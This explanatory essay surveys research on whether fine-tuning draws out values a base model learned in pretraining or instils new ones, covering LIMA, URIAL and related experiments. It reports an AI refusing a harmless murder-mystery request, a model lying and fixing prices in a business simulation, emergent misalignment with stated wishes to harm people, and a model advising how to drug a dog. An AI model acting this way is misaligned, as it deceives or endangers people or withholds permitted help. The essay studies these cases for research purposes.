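# Does preference fine-tuning elicit values learned in pretraining or instil new ones?

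## What would it mean for fine-tuning to elicit values instead of instilling them?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, including books, news, computer code and many online arguments. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Much of post-training relies on judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which of a model's answers are better. Developers often say this step aligns the model with human values.

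That description leaves open where the values come from. Pretraining text includes the voices of pacifists, bigots, nurses, con men and fictional robots, and a network that predicts such text well must be able to continue it in each of those voices. Preference fine-tuning might elicit values by making one of these voices the default, so that the model usually produces behaviour that the base model already produced with appreciable probability. Or it might instil values by producing behaviour that the base model lacked or gave very low probability.

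### From base model to assistant

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies how the opinions in models' answers change during post-training. It uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" to show what happens at each stage.

A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then goes straight on to the governor of Florida. After the immigration question, a base model might likewise add more survey questions or an angry forum reply. Bhatia and colleagues therefore append the word "Response:" to draw out an answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a fuller method in *The Persona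 Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, in which the question follows fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. A base model's pretraining prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different kinds of behaviour when a prompt casts it as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts *x*, pair each with a desired response *y*, and adjust the network's parameters to make −log π(*y*|*x*) small on average, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. For the immigration question, the response might weigh arguments on both sides, back more open borders, or decline to take a position. The training objective has the same form in each case, and training makes whichever response the writers chose more probable.

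In preference training, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score *r*. The model is fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B equals σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A response that scores two points higher than another therefore has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

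When a rater chooses between a response that favours immigration and one that opposes it, the choice gives the reward model evidence about which stance the rater prefers. If both responses decline to take a side and one is just friendlier, the choice gives evidence only about tone. The value gap of a preference dataset is how much its preferred and rejected responses differ in the values they express.

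In reinforcement learning, the model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score well. If the reward model gives high scores to answers that welcome immigrants, such answers become more common. A KL penalty limits the change by growing as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model but still relative to a reference model. Feedback training is the broader term for any training on human or AI judgements of a model's outputs.

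In Bhatia and colleagues' example, the base model answers the immigration question neutrally and the finished model answers in support. This shift alone isn't enough to determine whether fine-tuning elicited the support or instilled it, because a base model that usually answers neutrally may also answer in support a third of the time, or almost never.

Whether fine-tuning elicits values or instils them, it changes the model itself rather than adding a filter over a neutral core. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills. The pretraining data also has its own norms and omissions, so there is no value-neutral model underneath. Some products do have external filters, but these are separate from fine-tuning, and operators can add or remove them without retraining.

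### What experimenters count as a value

Researchers can't observe a model's values directly, so they use proxies, such as the stance a model takes on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues compiled 550 questions on eleven topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They sample five answers to each question and use another model, GPT-4o, to estimate the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. They then average each of the three probabilities over all questions on a topic and use the resulting vector as their measure of the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

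This measure is weakest in its neutral category. When the same researchers examined 500 neutral conversations from WildChat, a dataset they use for SFT, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussion. A neutral score on abortion may therefore reflect either a moderate position or a habit of declining the question.

Other experiments place a model in a situation and record whether it acts as its developers and users would want (an aligned action) or not (a misaligned one). Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Such actions are more closely related to harm than opinions are. They also depend heavily on the scenario, and an order to maximise profit itself cues the model to play a certain sort of businessman.

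Values can also mean the stable traits of a persona, a character that a model can portray, such as the assistant. These traits appear in the model's text and, in some studies, inside the network. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy and could produce the matching behaviour by strengthening those patterns.

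None of these proxies shows what a model would pursue if it had the means. In an example from Marks and colleagues, training leads a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model may now portray a well-informed character who lies, or it may switch, on this one subject, to an honest character whose knowledge ends in 2020. A tester sees the same denial either way. The essay also leaves open whether a finished assistant's goals are only those of the character or whether the network can acquire goals of its own.

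### Representing a value, acting it out, defaulting to it

The claim that a base model already "has" a value is ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that the network represents the value. For example, the network's internal activity distinguishes honest speech from deceit because predicting text well requires that distinction.

Acting out a value requires more, because the model must produce text that expresses the value when a prompt calls for it. Marks and colleagues describe a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants himself. In the completion, he writes her a lukewarm reference. The passage portrays ambition and disloyalty competently, but this doesn't show that the base model is disloyal.

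A default is stronger still. It is a tendency to act on the value when nothing in the prompt asks for it. A test in the same essay shows the difference. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and cut the text off just before the result. In one version, heads meant calculating a dice probability and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and with tails 1 per cent. Across fifty variants, it gave clearly higher probability to the tasks Anthropic had earlier found it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

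The base model could surely portray somebody who would rather not poison a city, but here post-training made that preference the default. This is still compatible with elicitation, because post-training may have promoted a character the base model could already portray. The base model's even split on a user's coin toss also doesn't settle how it would behave when a prompt casts it as the assistant.

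### A scale with two ends

Eliciting and instilling shade into each other. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, divide the range into four regions, with capabilities in mind:

- In a basin, the base model produces the behaviour reliably under ordinary sampling.
- In a tail, the behaviour is rare in any one attempt but turns up over many.
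- Behind a barrier, it depends on a chain of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes.
- In the unsupported region, the base model offers nothing to build on.

Training that stays within a model's basins and tails counts as elicitation. Going further takes search, tools or new information, and Li and Liu call the result creation. They base the distinction on what a model can produce in practice. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string, so if they counted everything it could possibly produce, all training would be elicitation.

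A small sample of a model's answers can miss the rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1 in 200 will usually be missing from ten attempts but will almost certainly appear in a thousand. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that base models can match or surpass their instruction-tuned versions when given enough attempts per problem. A hidden ability and a missing one may therefore look identical before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) build their theory from this observation in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

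Values fit this scale less neatly than skills do. A few samples from a base model will probably include an answer in favour of immigration, so a single supportive answer hardly ever needs instilling, but post-training aims for a consistent pattern. Suppose a base model answers fifty questions on immigration within one transcript and supports it in 40 per cent of answers on average. If each answer varies independently, the chance of fifty supportive ones is about 1 in 10^20, and a model that reliably gives all fifty has acquired something new. But the variation may come from the model imitating a mixture of authors, 40 per cent of whom are supportive throughout. The chance of fifty supportive answers is then 40 per cent, and fine-tuning only has to select the supportive authors.

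Marks and colleagues lean towards this view that fine-tuning picks an author. They think the strict version, in which fine-tuning only changes the probability of each author being the speaker, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The answer can also differ between kinds of behaviour. The Manning edition of Lambert's book describes RLHF as changing mainly style, tone and format, and sets out an "elicitation theory" in which post-training draws out potential already in the base model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and alignment teaches the model which format to use. The hypothesis does not address values separately.

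Refusal behaviour may be partly new even where the model's knowledge is not. One study cited by Marks and colleagues found that under 1 per cent of the internal features it examined were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often relate to refusal and similar behaviour. The same essay also gives mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning can teach new capabilities, though this evidence has limited relevance to values. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to learn the skill from scratch.

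### What each view predicts

The difference determines where developers should put their effort. If fine-tuning selects among values learned in pretraining, success depends on what those values are, but if it instils new ones, success depends on the feedback. In their pure forms, the two views make different predictions.

| | Fine-tuning selects values | Fine-tuning instils values |
|---|---|---|
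| Data needs | A few examples do most of the work | Many examples, with little general effect until they cover enough of the pattern |
| New pretraining data, same post-training | The finished model's values change | The finished model's values stay much the same |
| Persistence | Old tendencies stay within reach, and a little further training can restore them | New values displace old ones, and reversal takes training on a similar scale |
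| Rater error | Scattered errors do little harm if most ratings still point to the right character | Errors enter the model's values roughly in proportion |

Donoway and colleagues have worked out a theory behind the prediction about data. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer given its current predictions. They add these up and subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The difference measures how much generalisable information the training put into the parameters. As the dataset grows, the amount per example falls steadily in elicitation but may rise before it falls in teaching.

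However, if a model needs little data to learn something simple, that is weak evidence of elicitation. The same theory predicts that a model picks up an output format quickly even while it is learning an unfamiliar skill. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning and was tested on arithmetic and reasoning, so applying it to preferences and values is conjecture.

Earlier training can shift a task from teaching towards elicitation. When Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill such as multiplication, a task that had needed teaching came to look like elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The corresponding experiment for values changes how the pretraining text depicts AI systems and keeps later training fixed. Marks and colleagues cite such an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to a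 better-behaved assistant, as the selection view predicts.

If fine-tuning chooses between two characters, it can tolerate rater error. Suppose a rater favours the right character in 70 per cent of comparisons and makes mistakes independently. A typical run of twenty comparisons, with fourteen right and six wrong, then favours that character by odds of almost 900 to 1. But mistakes that all point the same way count as evidence for a different character. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple coding requests also led it to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this as selection of a character, since somebody who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too. When the prompts asked for insecure code outright, training on the same code no longer had the broad effect.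 The view that fine-tuning instils exactly what its examples contain gives no reason to expect the spread from code to malice, or its disappearance when only the request changed.

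## How can a thousand examples turn a base model into an assistant?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment mainly teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours that a base model already has, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune it "sufficiently". They didn't define "sufficiently", and later researchers had to define the hypothesis formally before they could test it properly.

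Other groups soon tried using even less, such as three examples in a prompt, answers without questions, or a few hand-written rules. All this work was done in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

The researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of specialist forums, along with 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 50 tasks from an academic collection. They wrote the other 200 prompts and answers themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in the consistent style of a helpful AI assistant. From Stack Exchange they kept only well-rated answers of moderate length and discarded any written in the first person. They were warier of Reddit, because its most popular answers are often jokes or trolling. Their choices therefore already reflected a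 judgement about how an assistant should behave.

They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on these examples. They used SFT alone, with no reward model or preference data, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". They then collected 300 test prompts, 230 of their own and 70 from Reddit, and showed crowd workers LIMA's answer next to another model's. The workers could prefer either answer or say that neither was significantly better.

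| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither significantly better | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's best-known figures add the first two columns, LIMA's wins and ties. Together, these show LIMA's answers were equal or preferred to GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, to Bard's in 58 per cent and to DaVinci003's in 65 per cent. The combined figures don't show how much more often LIMA lost to GPT-4 than beat it. When workers preferred one of the two answers, they chose GPT-4's about three times as often as LIMA's.

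Most of these comparisons also mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of pretraining, since GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 each started from a different base model. The comparison with Alpaca 65B avoids this problem because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same LLaMA model as LIMA. They fine-tuned Alpaca on 52,000 examples, and LIMA beat it with about a fiftieth of the data. The experiment included no preference-trained version of LLaMA 65B, so it can't show how much preference training would have added.

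To find out what made the examples effective, the researchers trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions scored higher than those trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, although the two sources also differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point, but using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not raise it further.

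A test of conversation gave more direct evidence of elicitation. None of the original 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten trials. The researchers then added 30 dialogues to the training data and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network how conversation works, so the base model must have learned most of that ability in pretraining.

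### Raters who reward style

Crowd workers may prefer an answer because it looks good, even when it is wrong. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model and sometimes made it worse. For example, ChatGPT and an imitation model gave answers about reinforcement learning that both open with an overview, list differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong.

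Zhou and colleagues reported no capability benchmarks, so we can't tell from their results whether LIMA's answers were as accurate as they were well presented. For the automatic grading, they told ChatGPT to give the top grade only to answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and they didn't mention factual accuracy in any of the six grade descriptions. Their finding that more data doesn't help may therefore mean only that a model learns the preferred layout early.

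Defenders of the small-data results can reply that benchmarks are flawed too, since some contain wrong answers and test questions can leak into training data. A better reply is that the hypothesis predicts flat benchmark scores, because it attributes capabilities to pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues found that adding imitation data left their scores flat, while moving to a larger base model raised them steadily. These results weaken the ratings as evidence that LIMA rivals better models, but support the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining.

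One of their results fits less well. Training LLaMA on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers modelled on a single factual benchmark significantly raised its accuracy on that benchmark, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The model may have learned new facts or become better at producing facts it already held, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Another objection is that average preference is the wrong measure for feedback training, because developers also use that training to make harmful or false answers rare. If a chatbot gave slightly better answers than a rival nine times in ten but abused the user the tenth time, it could win most comparisons and still be unfit for release. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response. The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, not how reliable the model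 is. Its corollary is more vulnerable to the objection, because whether 1,000 examples tune a model "sufficiently" depends on how many bad answers a developer can tolerate.

### Comparing two models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the effect of tuning in next-token probabilities. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted how the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's probabilities. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

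Over 1,000 questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the base model's first-ranked token at 77.7 per cent of positions and one of its top three at 92.2 per cent. In three pairs of base and tuned models, one tuned with RLHF and two with SFT only, the tuned model chose a token outside the base model's top three at between about 5 and 8 per cent of positions. These tokens were mostly words such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about dog breeds, the tokens for "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were among the base model's top three.

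Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the language style of an assistant. But a small share of changed tokens can still decide a whole answer. In a 200-token answer with 10 shifted tokens, the low end of their range, the base model ranks each shifted token fourth or lower. Each therefore has a probability of at most one in four, because three others are at least as likely. If the base model sampled its own words, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of choosing all ten. That figure applies to one exact wording, and many others could convey the same content. Still, the two models can agree on 95 per cent of the tokens in an answer that the base model would almost never write.

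The method also gives the base model the tuned model's earlier words as context. If the tuned model opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the base model has to continue a refusal, and it will probably predict most of the remaining words. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most in the first few tokens and less and less after that. They took this as evidence that tuning is superficial, since a base model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" can finish the answer fluently. Tuning may change only the opening, but the opening may determine whether the user gets help.

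The tuned Llama model received its standard instructions, which ask for safe and respectful answers, while the base model received a plain question-and-answer layout. Some of the shift in cautionary words may therefore come from the instructions rather than from training.

### An assistant made by prompting

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and called the method URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. The questions are about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and renewable energy. The answers open with a greeting, use numbered points where these suit the question, and end with a friendly summary or reminder. The same prompt precedes every new question,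 and the model's parameters don't change.

GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as clarity and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 malicious ones, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 with RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower with URIAL than with RLHF, at 4.33 compared with 4.47. When people compared 100 pairs of answers, they chose URIAL more often, but they called more than 70 per cent of the pairs ties. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

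*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with more models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up and a judge model scores the answers out of ten. URIAL's average score was lower than the official tuned version's for all nine base models, and the gap was often widest on the follow-up question. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI let the researchers use, scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. The released GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, and adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

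Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success comes from its decoding settings, the rules by which a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. URIAL always takes the most probable token, after a penalty on repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. Much of an assistant's behaviour was therefore already the base model's most probable output, but random sampling had obscured it. The tuned version scored well under almost any settings, so fine-tuning had made good answers reliable.

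The official versions had gone through far more training than a thousand examples, often including preference training, and their lead shows that the extra training helps. When Zhao and colleagues gave prompting and SFT the same number of good examples, they scored almost equally on first questions, but SFT did clearly better on follow-ups.

### Training on answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the training data to see what a base model needs. In one experiment they deleted every question from the LIMA examples and trained only on the answers, so the model could learn what answers look like but not which question each one answered. Its answers still won 43 per cent of comparisons against those of a model trained on the full examples, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. The untouched base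 model, Llama-2-7B, won 2.4 per cent.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already ranks answers that fit a question above those that don't, but gives every proper answer too little probability. They tested this by comparing the probabilities Llama-2-7B gave to a question's real answer and to the answer to some other question. The real answer had the higher probability in 80.4 per cent of cases before any tuning, and in 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning.

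As an invented example, suppose someone asks a base model for a tiramisu recipe. The model gives 60 per cent probability to continuing with further requests, 1 per cent to a tiramisu recipe and 0.01 per cent to a recipe for something else. If training on answers multiplies the weight of every recipe by a thousand and leaves the rest alone, the tiramisu recipe has more than 90 per cent of the weight among these three options, even though the training never had to teach the model which recipe goes with tiramisu.

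The training answers did not even need to be varied. The same group trained models on a single task each and tested them on general requests. Llama-2-7B's win rate was 23.7 per cent after training on school mathematics problems, 22.9 on poems, 16.9 on short Python programs and 14.6 on recipes. The model trained on mathematics answered ordinary questions in prose, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with chess moves.

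The researchers also addressed the worry about token counts. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, they point out, but it may be very hard to find the other 5 per cent and know what to play instead. They therefore tried to write the difference between a base model and an assistant by hand, as three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at each step. The rules steadily raise the chance that the answer ends, discourage repeated words, and raise or lower 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With all three, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of comparisons, and removing any one of them lowered the win rate by at least eight percentage points.

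This shows that a crude adjustment can turn a base model into an assistant, though not a polished one. The adjusted model had a win rate of only 24 per cent against a model trained on about a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. The pretraining data may also have contained instructions paired with answers, in which case the base models had already been trained on the task. But the group repeated its training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and found much the same pattern.

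### Safety as the nearest thing to a value

These experiments mostly measured whether answers were useful. Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring values with a small safety test. Their training set included 13 prompts that were toxic or malevolent to some degree, with answers that refused wholly or in part and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It had most trouble when the intent was implicit. One user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it. But when another user asked how to make a colleague leave his girlfriend, LIMA called it unethical to break up a happy couple.

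Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to almost 90%. The paper also reports no results on these prompts for the untuned LLaMA or for the rival systems. Without a score for the base model, the test can't show how much the 13 examples changed the model's responses.

Lin and colleagues did test a base model, and their grades for Llama-2-7B separate safety from helpfulness.

| How Llama-2-7B was set up | Helpfulness (1–5) | Safety (1–5) |
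|---|---|---|
| Question in a plain layout | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| A few plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Examples retrieved to match each question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Official chat version, with RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Retrieved examples made the model almost as helpful as the official version, but it still complied with most malicious requests. At least in this model, then, acting as an assistant is separable from acting safely.

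URIAL did make the model safer, and one variant suggests which part of the prompt was responsible. On the larger Llama-2-70B, the researchers kept the written rules describing a good assistant but cut the examples down to the one about renewable energy. The safety grade was 4.88, compared with 1.50 for the plain layout. An answer about solar panels and wind turbines can't have taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so the rules were probably responsible for most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that the rules made little difference to scores on MT-Bench, but that benchmark mainly tests instruction following.

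Since URIAL doesn't change the parameters, the base model must already have been able to behave safely after pretraining when a prompt described that behaviour, though it didn't do so by default. We can't tell from the average of 1.57 how rare safe answers were. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, about one in seven would have been fully safe, but a mixture of ones and twos gives the same average. In the first case, making safe answers the norm would be elicitation in a fairly plain sense. The second would leave more room for the view that training instils something.

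A high safety grade is also an imperfect sign of good values, because a model can get one by refusing too much. Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had the top grade of 5.00, declined to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that such stories might cause harm. Its base model, prompted with URIAL, offered ten ideas. Hewitt and colleagues found that base models also sometimes refuse by mistake, starting with words such as "I" or "We", and one of their rules makes these words much less likely. Lin and colleagues count "sorry" and "cannot" among the stylistic tokens. Whether alignment looks superficial therefore depends partly on whether refusals, such as declining to help with torture, count as style.

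None of these groups measured opinions on contested questions, such as whether to stop immigration. The account by Hewitt and colleagues suggests that a model tuned on recipes should show roughly the base model's opinions. If fine-tuning only raises the probability of answers in general, it raises answers both for and against immigration and leaves the balance between them where pretraining set it. A thousand examples picked for their sober, helpful tone might still shift that balance, because people who write in that tone may hold different opinions from the other writers in the pretraining text.

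## Does the superficial alignment hypothesis survive a precise test?

Zhou and colleagues supported their hypothesis mainly by asking people which of two answers they preferred. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right answers, and concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

### More examples keep helping

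They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 to 10,000 where the data allowed. They tested the models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. In every case accuracy *P* followed a power law, *P* = *aD*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results.

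For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36 per cent accuracy after 100 examples, 48 per cent after 1,000 and 62 per cent after the full 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. In coding, the same increase multiplies the model's score by only about 1.1.

These curves show that fine-tuning can achieve more with a large dataset than with a small one, though Zhou and colleagues had claimed only that a small one could tune a model "sufficiently". Donoway and colleagues expect roughly this pattern of steadily shrinking returns from elicitation, although their theory is stated in bits of information, not accuracy. The starting model also matters a great deal. On the fitted curves, Llama-3-70B does better in mathematics after 100 examples than the 8B model does after 1,000. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation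 of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a sharper difference between model sizes. Fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions drew substantial reasoning performance from a 32-billion-parameter model, while models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

The stronger part of the challenge concerns what the extra examples improve. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the thousand LIMA examples and another on a thousand GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time.

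GPT-4o also sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Most formatting errors disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more examples were added. The researchers report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors. This is weak evidence, because a wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a reasoning or arithmetic error, so the two counts would rise and fall together anyway. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

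In their last experiment, they tried to add knowledge that pretraining could not have supplied. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. A direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question might ask who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy fine-tuned on multi-step questions about older facts, giving each model the news either through further fine-tuning or in the prompt.

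| Correct answers out of 100 | Before the news | After fine-tuning on the news | With the news in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct questions | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, direct questions | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Base model, two-step questions | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-tuned copy, two-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The fine-tuning on news included the direct questions, so scores on those questions mostly measure memory. On two-step questions, this fine-tuning raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned copy's by 28, so the copy's higher final score came largely from its higher starting score. With the news in the prompt, however, the copy gained 44 points and the base model only 22, so the earlier reasoning fine-tuning had made the copy better at using information in the prompt.

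Fine-tuning can therefore instil facts. Learning a hundred facts this way is consistent with the hypothesis that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, but not with the strict reading that fine-tuning only selects from what the model already learned. All of these experiments used SFT, so they don't show what preference training would add.

### Changing only the last layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from reasoning inside the network, rather than by reading the answers as Raghavendra and colleagues did. In a language model, a stack of layers turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, which summarises what the model has computed from that text. A final output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues define superficial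 knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing *W* alone.

In one test, researchers froze all the layers of a base model that compute its final hidden state *h*. They then trained an adjustment Δ*W* to the output matrix *W* so that (*W* + Δ*W*)*h* gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the developer's finished chat model. They trained only on the chat model's probabilities, to avoid bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. The adjusted model can choose different words based on *h*, but it can't compute a better *h* from the same text.

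| Llama-2 model | GSM8K problems solved | Harmful requests given a fully harmful answer | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered all of the gain on safety and on a separate test of toxic language, but only a little over half of the gain in mathematics. It recovered nearly all of the gain on truthfulness in the smaller model and two thirds in the larger one. Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model showed a similar pattern, except that Mistral with a new output layer still answered 12 per cent of harmful requests in full, compared with 6 per cent for its official version.

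A word problem about pastries shows where the method falls short. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new output layer, the same model opened with "To find the total cost", worked out the cost of each item correctly, and then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The new layer made the base model work step by step, which helps a good deal in mathematics, but adding the three numbers depends on the frozen layers.

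Safety depends much more on how an answer starts. Like Lin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the base and tuned models differed most at the beginning of an answer. The new output layer removed nearly all of that difference over roughly the first ten tokens. The layer can produce different openings for a request to build a bomb and a question about pastries only if *h* already differs between the two in a way the layer can use, and the base model learned to compute *h* in pretraining.

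Every request in the safety test was harmful, so the perfect score does not rule out the kind of excessive refusal seen in Llama-2-70B-Chat. The researchers did not test for this with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They also drew the training and test questions from the same datasets.

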